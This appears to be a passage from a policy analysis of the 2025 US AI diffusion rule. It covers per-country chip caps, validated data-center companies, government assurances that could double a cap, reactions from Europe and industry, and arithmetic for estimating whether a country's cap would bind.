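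Google was well above that average, with about 5 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, mostly in chips of its own design. Seven percent of that is 350,000. Replacing the smaller company in the table with Google would raise the country's total to about 771,000 and reduce the cap's share to 6.5%.

The White House had predicted that a 7% share would probably amount to "hundreds of thousands of chips." To place 200,000 H100s in one country, a company would have needed about 2.9 million worldwide. That was about three times the five companies' average when BIS issued the rule, but close to their average a year later. If all five had been universally validated and had chosen the same country at the end of 2025, together they could have placed about a million H100-equivalents there, equal to 20 country caps.

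Because of the 25% limit on all capped countries together, a universally validated company could have placed a full 7% in only three of them, leaving 4% for all the others. Countries would have had to compete for these investments. Nationally validated companies had no worldwide limit, but BIS could attach extra conditions to an authorization depending on the location.

The largest unknown is how many companies would have passed the vetting. They had to meet US government security standards for highly sensitive data and have an accredited outside assessor certify their compliance every year. They also had to have no ties to the militaries and intelligence services of Tier 3 countries, and to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies based there. Large American cloud providers already had experience with US government security rules. A telecom company that had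 built its network with Huawei equipment could have faced costly replacements to qualify.

The number of validated companies affects the total a country could have acquired far more than any ambiguity in the counting. A second nationally validated company would have raised the total to about 811,000 H100-equivalents, 6% of it under the cap. With no validated companies, the country could have acquired about 101,000, roughly half under its cap and half through small orders.

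## How a government agreement could double the cap

The government of a capped country could seek a higher cap by promising the United States that it would protect advanced chips. If US officials accepted the promise, BIS could raise the cap from 790 million TPP to as much as 1.58 billion, or about 99,800 H100s. BIS described this option in one short paragraph of the regulation, § 742.6(b)(10)(iii)(C), and a longer passage of the preamble, but left much open, including exactly what a government had to promise.

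### From a promise to a higher cap

The Departments of State and Commerce would have led the talks. If the US government decided that a country's assurances were "appropriate", the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have added the country to the list in paragraph (b) of supplement no. 5 to part 740. BIS would then have reviewed licence applications for that country as before, but against the doubled cap.

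The regulation allowed an increase of "up to 100%", so a country's cap could at most double. US officials could have accepted a government's assurances and raised its cap by only 20%, to 948 million TPP. The heading of paragraph (b) describes the listed countries as "subject to a higher country allocation", which suggests every listed country would have received some increase. But BIS gave no method for choosing the size of the increase, and the list had no place to record it.

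Summaries of the rule tended to omit the words "up to". The White House told governments that they "can double their chip caps" by signing an arrangement, and Perkins Coie told its clients that a country could raise its quota by 100%.

Even with a doubled cap, a country would have stayed in Tier 2. Its companies could not have bought chips under the Tier 1 exemption or applied for universal validation, because both depended on paragraph (a). American cloud providers with universal validation would still have faced the 7% limit there.

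A company could also start the process. If a sale would have taken a country over its cap, the seller could request an "upward departure" in its licence application and give contact details for foreign officials with whom BIS could discuss assurances. Suppose Poland had 100 million TPP left under its cap when a seller applied to ship 288 million TPP of B200s to Warsaw. The seller could have named officials at a Polish ministry for BIS to contact.

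BIS did not say whether it would keep such an application open during the talks or refuse it and let the seller apply again. The seller could have lost its customer during a long negotiation. The increase in the cap would also have applied to Poland as a whole, so a competitor with an order ready could have used it first.

### What a government had to promise

In the rule's passages on higher caps, BIS asked only for a commitment to protect advanced chips. The White House described broader arrangements that would align a country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States, and also wrote of "shared values" in how countries develop and use AI. It did not explain the mention of clean energy, which may have referred to powering data centers. A government could not have told from these documents whether an energy policy Washington disliked would count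 against it.

Export controls were probably the core of such an agreement. According to *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a client note from the law firm Gibson Dunn, the common feature of Tier 2 countries was that Washington believed they had not yet adopted controls on AI chips and computing power like those in Tier 1. If that is right, the most valuable promise would have been to stop companies from re-exporting chips to China, and perhaps from renting computing power to Chinese customers. Tier 2 included EU members and Singapore as well as countries that US officials considered likelier smuggling routes, so Washington might have wanted quite different promises from different governments.

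Officials said little in public about raising the caps. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan and two other officials, none of whom mentioned this. The release promised access to large clusters for "entities and destinations" that accepted security measures, but its description of the country caps covers the policy of denial but not higher caps.

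BIS answered questions about validated companies on its guidance page but provided no template there for government assurances. The same was true of a later version of the page, which had a dashboard that BIS had last updated on 10 February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office.

### Microsoft and G42 as a possible model

The United Arab Emirates is a recent example of security promises made in return for American technology. In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Emirati AI company with government backing. Raimondo helped broker the deal, according to Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024) reported that G42 had agreed with BIS in 2023 to reduce its presence in China or face possible US penalties.

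Microsoft announced that an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" would govern its work with G42 on security and compliance. Despite the name, the agreement was between the two companies, which had consulted both governments while drafting it. Each company had to give security assurances to its own government. A month later, Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024) reported that no direct agreement between the United States and the Emirates covered the transfer of sensitive technology. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said then that many details were unsettled, including how to protect model weights.

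Some of the safeguards became public in December, when Axios' *Scoop* (2024) described the US licence for chips going to a Microsoft-run facility in the Emirates. The licence barred access for people physically in China, the Chinese government, staff of any organization headquartered in China, and people under US Treasury sanctions. It also barred anyone from using the chips to train models for people from arms-embargoed countries.

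There is little evidence that the Microsoft–G42 deal was the template for the assurances in the rule. BIS did not mention the deal when it explained the rule. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, presents the partnership as an example of the Biden administration's support for AI in the Gulf and the diffusion rule as an example of its constraints. G42's concessions in China and the limits on who could use the chips also resemble the conditions that BIS later set for validated companies. But to raise the Emirates' cap, Washington would have needed a commitment from the Emirati government.

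The United States and the Emirates reached an agreement on AI cooperation in September 2024, when Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed visited President Biden, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*. When BIS published the diffusion rule four months later, it did not list the Emirates as having given assurances. The US government evidently did not consider the cooperation agreement enough at the time.

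### Whether validated companies needed an agreement too

A company like G42 stood to get far more chips through national validation than from a share of a doubled cap. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, used G42 as its example of a company that could benefit from validation. In July 2025, after the Trump administration had dropped the rule, Smith still called for a system in which companies like G42 could qualify for American technology, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE* (2025).

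Under the diffusion rule, though, a company's own security measures might not have been enough. Two passages of the regulation cover the role of governments in national validation, and they seem to conflict:

- Under § 748.15, assurances from the country where the company wanted to build "may be sought" before BIS validated it. This sounds optional.
- Under paragraph 12 of supplement no. 10, a company from a capped country was eligible "if there is a government-to-government arrangement" between its government and the United States. This sounds like a requirement.

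The stricter reading is better. Section 748.15 itself directs applicants to follow supplement no. 10, so the "if" in paragraph 12 is more than guidance. The paragraph's next sentence allows BIS to revoke a national validation if either government rescinds the arrangement, which would make little sense if companies could be validated without one.

On this reading, the "may be sought" passage still has a purpose because it concerns a different government. Paragraph 12 refers to the company's own government, and § 748.15 refers to the host country's. A Polish company that wanted to build in Portugal would have needed an arrangement between Poland and the United States, and US officials could also have asked Portugal for assurances. For a Polish company building in Poland, both provisions refer to the Polish government, and the arrangement was a condition.

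However, neither the preamble's description of national validation nor the White House fact sheet mentions this condition, and an applicant might have cited the omission to argue for leniency. BIS never resolved the point in its published guidance.

BIS also did not explain whether a single agreement could both raise a country's cap and make its companies eligible for validation. The White House called the agreements that would double caps "arrangements," and paragraph 12 uses the same word, so one agreement may have been meant to serve both purposes. If so, a government negotiating on behalf of its largest data-center company could have received a higher cap in the same deal.

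### What doubling was worth

A full doubling would have added about 49,900 H100s to what a country could license by the end of 2027. This was modest compared with the allowance for a single nationally validated company, which slightly exceeded the doubled cap in the last quarter of 2025, when it reached 1.5825 billion TPP. In 2027 the company's allowance was 3.2 times the doubled cap.

A large American cloud provider could also have brought in more chips than doubling the cap would have added. A company with universal validation could place up to 7% of its worldwide total in one country, so it needed about 713,000 H100-equivalents to place 49,900 there. On Epoch AI's estimates, the five largest owners already averaged more than that when BIS issued the rule, enough to place roughly 59,000 to 66,000 in one country. By the end of 2025, the average company among the five could have placed about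 196,000.

If national validation depended on a government agreement, the agreement could have allowed a country many more chips than the doubling alone. The table shows the possible total at the end of 2027 for the previous section's example country, with and without an agreement.

| Route | H100-equivalents without an agreement | H100-equivalents with an agreement and a fully doubled cap |
|---|---|---|
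| Country cap | 49,901 | 99,803 |
| One nationally validated company | None | 319,875 |
| One universally validated company | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| Small orders | 50,976 | 50,976 |
| Total | 170,877 | 540,654 |

The agreement would have roughly tripled the country's total, but the higher cap accounts for less than a seventh of the gain. On the looser reading of the regulation, the country could have had its nationally validated company without the agreement, which would then have raised the total by only about 10%, from 490,752.

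Doubling the cap would have mattered most to countries without a company that could pass the vetting, and to countries that American cloud providers had passed over. It would also have helped a buyer that could not meet the conditions for validation, perhaps because its network depended on Chinese equipment. Such a buyer could have used ordinary licences to build a cluster of nearly 100,000 H100s if nobody else in the country had used the doubled cap.

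The world's AI computing power tripled during 2025, so even a doubled cap would have been a smaller share of it at the end of the year than the ordinary cap was at the start.

An agreement could also have created a new risk for the country that signed it. If either side later withdrew, BIS could have revoked the national validations that depended on it and, "as appropriate", stopped universally validated companies from operating there. Those companies did not need an agreement to enter a country, so by signing one, a government could have put American-owned data centers at risk as well as its own.

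### The empty list

BIS published paragraph (b) in January 2025 with a heading but no countries under it. The list was still empty in CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), dated 28 July. It is unclear whether any government had opened talks about a higher cap.

Governments had little pressure to join the list, since sellers needed no licence for most capped countries until 15 May. Just before that date, BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). After that, a government had nothing to gain from joining, since nobody was enforcing the ordinary cap.

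The United States could still make agreements with other governments without the list. In May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described "bespoke government-to-government deals" as one possible course for the Trump administration, which could use chip exports as leverage in wider negotiations. The administration reached separate agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia that year.

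Tom's Hardware reported that a later US draft rule, which the government withdrew in 2026, would probably also have required security assurances between governments before a company could install 200,000 or more GB300s in one country. That many GB300s have a combined TPP of 12 billion, more than seven times the doubled cap.

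## Why every country got the same number, and the objections

BIS gave India and Malta the same cap, 790 million TPP. It explained why it was capping countries but published no calculation behind the figure. Much of the argument in early 2025 was about whether one cap could achieve BIS's aims in more than a hundred countries that had little in common.

### BIS's reasons for a cap

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to limit how many chips ended up with owners it had not vetted, because it thought those chips were the most likely to be diverted to China. BIS wrote in the rule's preamble that the caps would "limit the risk of diversion". A cap restricted how many such chips could accumulate in any one country before someone diverted them.

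The caps did little to limit the worldwide total, however. Ken Glueck counted about 143 capped countries in *America Last* (2025). He was an executive vice president at Oracle, an American cloud company that lobbied against the rule. At 49,901 H100s each, those countries' caps add up to about 7.1 million chips, more than the roughly 6.7 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold worldwide by the start of 2025. If the caps had reduced smuggling, it would have been by preventing large stocks from building up in a few convenient places.

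The Carnegie Endowment noted that smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia after Washington imposed controls on Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023, and expected new controls to push it on again, perhaps to India or Latin America. Capping every country outside Tier 1 and Tier 3 would have left smugglers with no obvious place to go next. This is a good argument for capping all those countries at once, though it doesn't explain why they needed the same cap. Small orders also remained a weak point because they didn't count toward any country's cap, so a smuggler with several front companies could have sought up to 1,699 H100s a year through each.

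BIS also meant the cap to push data-center owners to apply for validated status. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) described the rule as an attempt to set the export and security terms of the AI market. Exemption from the cap was the main reward for companies that accepted those terms. A fixed cap suited this purpose better than a rising one. The allowance for a nationally validated company was set to grow eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, so a company would have given up more each year by staying outside the program.

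BIS's remaining reason was that buyers in capped countries would still be able to develop "any AI models short of the frontier", meaning anything but the largest and most advanced models of the day. It also wanted time to study the risks of each generation of models before the largest clusters spread around the world. People in capped countries could meanwhile keep using the best American models over the internet, because BIS did not restrict that use.

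These aims conflict. The cap had to be low enough to constrain companies if it was to push them toward validation, but fairly high if a country was to be able to develop every model short of the frontier. Lennart Heim acknowledged a similar tension in the rule as a whole in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a paper for the American research organization RAND that appeared the day after the rule took effect. He described the rule as an attempt to maintain the lead of the United States and its partners, manage security risks and spread the benefits of AI, and called these "seemingly competing objectives". The rule used computing power to pursue all three, because a government that controls the supply of chips can influence where AI development takes place.

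### The missing calculation

BIS did explain its numbers for nationally validated companies. It studied how large a cluster developers needed to train the largest models and how fast those clusters were likely to grow. It then set each quarter's limit at about the cluster size needed 12 months earlier, which it described as one generation behind.

The preamble contains no such explanation for the country cap. BIS called the caps "uniform default country allocations", gave the figure and went on to the paperwork. Glueck wrote that the rule's allocations were "seemingly picked from thin air", which is a fair description of what BIS published about this one, whatever analysis it may have done in private. (Glueck said the same of TPP itself, but BIS had been using that measure since October 2023.)

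The schedule for validated companies gives some idea of how the cap compared with the largest clusters. If each limit was a year behind those clusters, BIS must have thought that the largest cluster in early 2025 had about 120,000 H100s, the limit for early 2026. By the same reasoning, it expected the largest cluster in early 2026 to have about 320,000.

| Period | Largest cluster implied by BIS's schedule, in H100-equivalents | Country cap as a share |
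|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | 40,000 | 125% |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 60,000 | 83% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 120,000 | 42% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 320,000 | 16% |

The cap therefore matched the largest clusters of the first half of 2024. A country that put its whole allowance into one data center would have been less than a year behind on this measure when BIS issued the rule, and about three and a half years behind by the end of 2027.

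The largest AI clusters were also larger than BIS's schedule implied. By February 2025, xAI's Colossus 1 had 200,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the 120,000 implied by the schedule. In June, another site reached 300,000, compared with an implied 170,000. The gap between the cap and the largest clusters was therefore wider than BIS had planned for.

### A training run on one country's cap

BIS's claim about models "short of the frontier" can be checked with some arithmetic. Suppose one company had held an entire country's cap in H100s and connected them in a single cluster. Each chip can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40% of that speed. Assume also that the run lasts 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds:

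49,901 × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

This is above the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations that BIS set for its new control on the weights of the most advanced models. Government experts had advised that models trained with this much computation would make dangerous activities significantly easier. The cluster would have reached the threshold after 59 days.

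| Cluster | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| One year's small-order allowance (1,699 H100s) | 5.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.7 years |
| Country cap in GB300s (13,166) | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 88 days |
| Country cap in H100s (49,901) | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 59 days |
| Doubled cap in H100s (99,803) | 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 29 days |
| Colossus 1 in February 2025 (200,000 H100-equivalents) | 6.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 15 days |
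| Largest site in June 2025 (300,000 H100-equivalents) | 9.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 10 days |

These figures all assume 16-bit training at 40% of peak speed. Training in 8-bit could have roughly doubled them, and a longer run would also have produced a larger model.

In January 2025, a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations was close to the frontier. BIS described models of that size as the next generation and knew of no open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) above the threshold. A few months later, the largest sites could pass it in two weeks or less. Developers seldom publish how many operations they use, so these figures show what the largest clusters could do rather than what any company did. As a rough guide to 2026, a 90-day run on a quarter of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would take about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, 13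 times the threshold and more than eight times what the whole cap would have allowed.

So BIS was right about 2025, provided one buyer held the entire cap. Its claim grew weaker with each later year. In 2027 a country could still have trained a model at the 10<sup>26</sup> line, but the cap would have been too small for many larger models that by then would also have been "short of the frontier".

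The condition about one buyer matters just as much. The run needed about 32,500 H100s, two-thirds of the cap, to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. If three companies had shared the allowance equally, none could have reached that total in that time. A company also needs chips to run its model for customers after training, and these would have come out of the same allowance.

A developer that trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would also have faced limits on exporting its weights, because BIS's control on model weights covered models trained abroad on chips subject to US export rules. A Polish company with a closed model above that threshold would have needed a US licence to send the weights to India, and BIS's default would have been to refuse it. The control exempted models less capable than the best open-weight model, so the company might have escaped it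 as open models improved.

### India, Malta and Yemen

The uniform cap allowed small countries far more chips per person than large ones. India has about 1.45 billion people and Malta about 570,000, so Malta's allowance per person was roughly 2,500 times India's.

| Country | Approximate population | People per H100 under a full cap |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1.45 billion | 29,000 |
| Poland | 37 million | 740 |
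| Switzerland | 9 million | 180 |
| Malta | 570,000 | 11 |

The gap is almost as striking relative to national income. At 2025 prices, a full allocation of H100s cost about $1.3 billion, around a twentieth of Malta's yearly economic output and a three-thousandth of India's. Malta was unlikely to buy that many chips, so in practice a uniform cap restricted large economies and left most small ones alone. The pressure on companies to seek validation would have been just as uneven. An agreement with Washington could double a country's cap, but that does little to reduce a 2,500-fold difference.

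BIS did not answer this objection in the preamble, but its concern with training suggests a reply. A cluster of 50,000 H100s can train the same model in Malta as in India. If the danger comes from the size of the cluster, the country's population is irrelevant. A cap per person would have let India build clusters that BIS wanted to keep under vetted owners. India also had more large companies that might have qualified for validation, each with its own allowance, although they would probably have needed an agreement between the US and Indian governments first.

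The reply is much less convincing for chips that run finished models. The number of these chips a country needs depends on how many people and businesses use the models. Glueck listed hospitals, banks checking for money laundering, business software and games as uses that could not threaten national security, and argued that a cloud provider knows where its chips are and what they are used for. BIS could not separate these uses from training under the cap, because TPP measures the hardware and a buyer can generally switch the same chips from running models to training them. A cap low enough to prevent a very large training cluster in India would also have restricted ordinary services there.

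Critics also objected that the cap ignored how risky a country was. Glueck noted that the rule put Yemen in the same category as Israel, while SemiAnalysis (2025) contrasted Yemen with Singapore, which is allowed to buy American F-35 fighter jets. The objection is weaker for risky countries, because BIS still had to approve each large order and could have refused a doubtful buyer in Yemen long before the country came near its cap. But Israel got no extra room for being a safer place to send chips, unless its government negotiated a higher cap or its companies passed BIS's vetting.

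### A divided European Union

The loudest government complaints came from Europe. The rule put ten EU countries in Tier 1 and capped the other 17, including Poland, Austria, Portugal, Greece and the three Baltic states. According to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), members of the Parliament warned that the rule divided the member states into tiers and posed a significant challenge to the single market, which is supposed to let goods and services move freely among EU countries.

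Under the certificate that Tier 1 buyers had to sign, a German company could have sold its chips freely to a French company but would have needed American approval to sell them to a Polish one. It could still have rented computing power to Polish developers for most purposes, though not enough to train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

The European Commission argued in the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* that letting the EU buy chips without limits was in America's interest, and called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported fears that the controls could derail plans to train AI models on European supercomputers. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) said the rule treated NATO allies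 unequally.

Poland objected most strongly. PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025) quoted the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, who called the decision "incomprehensible" and said Washington had not told Poland beforehand. Gawkowski wanted all EU countries to receive the same treatment. After a Polish deputy foreign minister spoke to the US ambassador, the foreign ministry said the US had committed to consultations.

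The Polish government did not expect to run short of chips soon. Gawkowski's deputy, Dariusz Standerski, said on Polish radio that the limit would not halt AI development in Poland in 2025 or 2026. Notes from Poland (2025) reported him as saying that the country was using less than 10% of the limit, while CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland's long-term tech planning* (2025) reported the same remark as a forecast that Poland would use less than 10% during 2025. Even if the remark was a forecast for one year, three years of purchases at that rate would have used less than a third of the cap. Some Poles objected to the ranking itself. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, took the rule to mean that countries like Poland should forget about building their own superintelligence.

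Switzerland, which is outside the EU, had a similar complaint. Glueck wrote that a leaked draft had put 20 countries in the top group, and that the final version dropped Switzerland and Poland. Swissinfo reported that the federal technology institutes were dismayed and that the economics minister, Guy Parmelin, intended to try to overturn the decision. In *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland's AI Potential*, the Swiss technology group CH++ found the ranking "difficult to understand" for a longstanding partner and called for negotiations. The group pointed to national validation as a way to get more chips, but thought many organizations would struggle with the security requirements.

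BIS named its criteria for Tier 1 but did not publish how any country scored. A cap on an EU country with weaker enforcement would not have stopped a smuggler from bringing in chips from Germany, because customs officers do not routinely check goods crossing between member states. This weakens the possible case for judging EU countries separately, which is that national authorities issue export licences and some may enforce the rules better than others.

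Because the rule treated EU members as separate countries, the 17 capped members had a combined allowance of about 848,000 H100s for some 130 million people. India had more than ten times as many people and a seventeenth of the allowance. Europeans therefore had a much stronger case that the rule treated EU members unequally than that the capped members would lack computing power.

### Whether buyers would have turned to China

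American companies warned that customers who could not buy enough Nvidia chips would buy Chinese ones. Oracle began this campaign before BIS published the rule. Glueck (2024) predicted in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* that the United States would lose most of the world's advanced AI deployments to China. A few weeks later, Glueck (2025) wrote in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* that the draft would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80%.

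That last figure cannot refer to sales. Epoch AI estimates that all countries other than the United States and China together received only 18% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and some of that went to Tier 1 countries such as Japan and Germany. Sellers could also have kept supplying capped countries up to the cap, and validated companies beyond it. The sales at risk were large orders above the cap from buyers without validated status.

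Ned Finkle, who ran government affairs at Nvidia, said the rule threatened to "squander America's hard-won technological advantage" and would do nothing for US security. He also complained that it would control technology found in ordinary gaming PCs, but companies could still have sent gaming cards to most of the world without a licence. According to Fortune (2025), the Semiconductor Industry Association also objected that American chipmakers would lose market share abroad. Nvidia and Oracle had a lot to lose from limits on foreign sales, which is a reason to check their forecasts but doesn't make them wrong.

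Independent analysts in early 2025 doubted that Chinese suppliers could take over quickly. Harithas put Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, one to two generations behind Nvidia and did not expect it to fill the gap in the short term. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, criticized the rule as Cold War thinking but also judged that Nvidia's Chinese rivals were struggling to catch up.

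Glueck conceded that Chinese technology might be "inferior for now" but argued that buyers could make up for slower chips by using more of them, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just released a strong model reportedly trained on less powerful hardware. MERICS drew a different lesson from DeepSeek because the company still relied on Nvidia's chips. Using more chips also requires a supplier that can make enough of them. If a Chinese chip had half the TPP of an H100, its maker would have had to export almost 100,000 chips to match a single country's cap. It would also have had to supply customers at home who could not legally buy Nvidia's best products.

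The conditions for validation would also have discouraged switching, because a company that filled a shortage with Huawei hardware would have hurt its chances of getting a much larger supply from Nvidia.

The defenders had the better argument over the short term. Glueck's warning was more plausible for the years around 2027, when Chinese chipmakers would have had time to improve and the cap would have been small by world standards. Glueck also expected demand from capped countries to speed up that improvement by giving Chinese manufacturers paying customers, so that Beijing would no longer need to subsidize them directly. Huawei's sales up to late 2026 cannot show which side was right, because BIS never enforced the caps and so they never forced any buyer to look for a Chinese supplier.

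### Planning beyond 2027

BIS said it had set the cap for three years at a time "to provide predictability", but three years is short for a company planning a data center. Finding a site, arranging power and constructing the building can take much of that time, and the owner then expects to replace the chips more than once over the building's life.

BIS had set no cap for 2028, but under the preamble its licensing policies would continue to apply unless it changed the regulation. A country that had used up its cap by December 2027 might have remained under the policy of denial in January 2028 because BIS had not yet chosen a new number. This was Standerski's main worry. According to CIJ Europe, Standerski said the limit created long-term uncertainty because the US administration's decisions were arbitrary and often "detached from established trade rules".

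BIS said it stopped at 2027 because security needs, world politics and the AI industry were all changing. The industry's growth in early 2025 supports that caution. The largest data centers outgrew BIS's schedule for validated companies within weeks, and a schedule running to 2030 would probably have been much less accurate.

BIS could have used a formula instead, such as a fixed share of the world's computing power for each country. Companies would then have known the rule in advance, though not the resulting number. BIS had already done something similar for universally validated companies, whose limits were percentages of what they owned. Glueck disliked that approach too, arguing that a given number of chips in a country "are either a problem or not". A percentage lets the permitted number grow even if the danger from each chip stays the same. Which approach is better depends on what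 BIS was trying to prevent. A percentage makes sense if it was worried about clusters at the frontier, because the dangerous number of chips rises as the frontier moves. A fixed number is easier to defend if it was worried about a particular capability, such as help with making weapons.

Companies and foreign governments also complained that BIS had not consulted them. Nvidia said the rule was "drafted in secret", and Glueck asked the government to withdraw it, publish a proposal and hear from industry first. In the preamble, BIS described a year of work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies, but mentioned no consultation with companies or allies. Both groups had still learned enough about the rule to object in advance. Fortune reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against it without success, and the European Commission said it had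 already raised its concerns with the Biden administration.

BIS eased some details for companies between the draft and the final rule. Glueck had complained that the draft gave companies 60 days to comply, and BIS allowed about 120. Glueck had also asked whether replacing old chips would count against a country's cap, which BIS answered in the preamble with its provision for chips that failed or left the country.

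BIS invited comments on the rule under docket BIS-2025-0001. On 29 April 2025, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, endorsed the rule's main security aims and warned that even a short pause in controls could lead to stockpiling and smuggling. It also reported substantial concern among America's partners about the rule's complexity, and urged policymakers not to design controls the government lacked the capacity to enforce. The comment period closed on 15 May, two days after the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule.

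## Testing whether the cap would bind

A cap binds if it stops purchases that buyers would otherwise have made. Standerski expected Poland to use less than a tenth of its limit in 2025, while Harithas expected the rule to upset data-center plans in Malaysia and India. Both could have been right, because countries' plans differed greatly. Checking such forecasts means estimating how many chips a country would have bought by the end of 2027. Few buyers publish that number, but developers announce how much electricity their data centers will use, so most estimates start from that figure, in megawatts (MW).

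### From megawatts to TPP

The calculation has six steps:

1. Start with the data-center capacity planned in the country by the end of 2027.
2. Multiply by the share meant for AI.
3. Subtract the capacity taken up by chips exported before 2025, which never counted against the cap.
4. Divide by the power each new chip needs, including cooling, to get the number of chips.
5. Multiply by the chip's TPP.
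6. Subtract chips that would have come through exempt channels, mainly validated end users.

If more than 790 million TPP remains, the cap would probably have been binding.

### Power per chip

An H100 uses about 700 watts on its own, based on the 5,600 watts that Nvidia's *HGX H100 PCF Summary* gives for a board of eight. But Nvidia lists a maximum of about 10.2 kilowatts (kW) for its own complete eight-chip server, or 1.275 kW per chip.

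The building then adds cooling and losses from converting power. Engineers measure these with power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, put the average PUE of AI data centers at 1.10 for 2025. A full cap of H100s would therefore have needed about 70 MW:

- 1.275 kW × 1.10 = 1.4025 kW per chip
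- 49,901 chips × 1.4025 kW = 70 MW

Pilz and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which multiplies the chip's 700 watts by 2.03 to cover all the other hardware, including network switches and storage. That gives 78 MW. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the figures some owners reported, although the correlation could be just as high if every estimate were 20% too high.

The hardware reseller OpenZeka lists the power draw of a rack of 72 GB300 chips as about 135 kW, with a range of 132 to 142 kW. ServerSimply's *Inside Supermicro GB300 NVL72* gives 132 to 140 kW. At 135 kW per rack, each chip needs 1.875 kW, or 2.06 kW with cooling. The cap would have allowed 13,166 GB300s, which would fill 183 racks and need 27 MW with cooling. Switches and storage outside the racks might bring that to 30 MW.

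The GB200 falls in between. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), reports that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of them on more than 200 MW in December 2025, or at least 2 kW per chip.

| Chip | Number within the cap | Power per chip, with cooling | Power for a full cap | TPP per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
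| H100 | 49,901 | 1.40 kW | 70 MW | 11 million |
| GB200 | 19,750 | About 2 kW | 40 MW | 20 million |
| GB300 | 13,166 | 2.06 kW | 27 MW | 29 million |

The drop from 70 MW to 40 MW reflects real efficiency gains. The further drop to 27 MW comes entirely from the GB300's high 4-bit rating, since at 8 bits it delivers about as much TPP per megawatt as the GB200.

A worldwide estimate gives a similar result. The Decoder (2026) reported Epoch AI's finding that more than 15 million H100-equivalents were using over 10 gigawatts (GW), or roughly 0.67 kW each. At that rate, running all the chips allowed under the cap would have taken about 33 MW.

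When a developer announces only the power available to computers, the 10% for cooling should be removed from these figures. The PUE of 1.10 comes from American data, and sites in hot countries may need more cooling. At a PUE of 1.43, the average for all US data centers in 2023, running a full cap of chips would have taken 91 MW with H100s or 35 MW with GB300s.

### A worked example

Suppose a capped country has 300 MW of data centers planned by the end of 2027, half of it for AI. Older chips already occupy 10 MW of the AI capacity, and operators intend to fill the other 140 MW with GB300s. Suppose also that 70% of the new chips would come through exempt channels. That is close to the 71% of world AI computing power that Epoch AI attributes to the five largest American cloud and internet companies, though their share in any one country could be very different.

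- 300 MW × 50% = 150 MW for AI
- 150 MW − 10 MW = 140 MW for new chips
- 140 MW ÷ 2.0625 kW = 67,879 GB300s
- 67,879 × 60,000 TPP = 4,073 million TPP
- 4,073 million × 30% = 1,222 million TPP under ordinary licences

The result is 1.5 times the cap, so buyers without validated status would have had to give up about a third of their planned purchases. A doubled cap would have covered all of their plans.

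A quicker test compares power capacity instead of TPP. The buyers who needed ordinary licences had 30% of 140 MW, or 42 MW, which is more than the 27 MW needed for a full cap of GB300s. If they had chosen H100s, they would have been well under the 70 MW limit, but with much less computing power.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | TPP under ordinary licences | Multiple of the cap |
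|---|---|---|
| None | 1,222 million | 1.5 |
| Developers build only half the planned capacity | 567 million | 0.7 |
| The AI share is 25% instead of 50% | 567 million | 0.7 |
| Older chips occupy 5 MW instead of 10 MW | 1,265 million | 1.6 |
| Buyers needing ordinary licences have 15% of new chips instead of 30% | 611 million | 0.8 |
| Half the new chips arrive after 2027 | 611 million | 0.8 |
| Each chip needs half as much power | 2,444 million | 3.1 |
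| Buyers choose H100s | 474 million | 0.6 |

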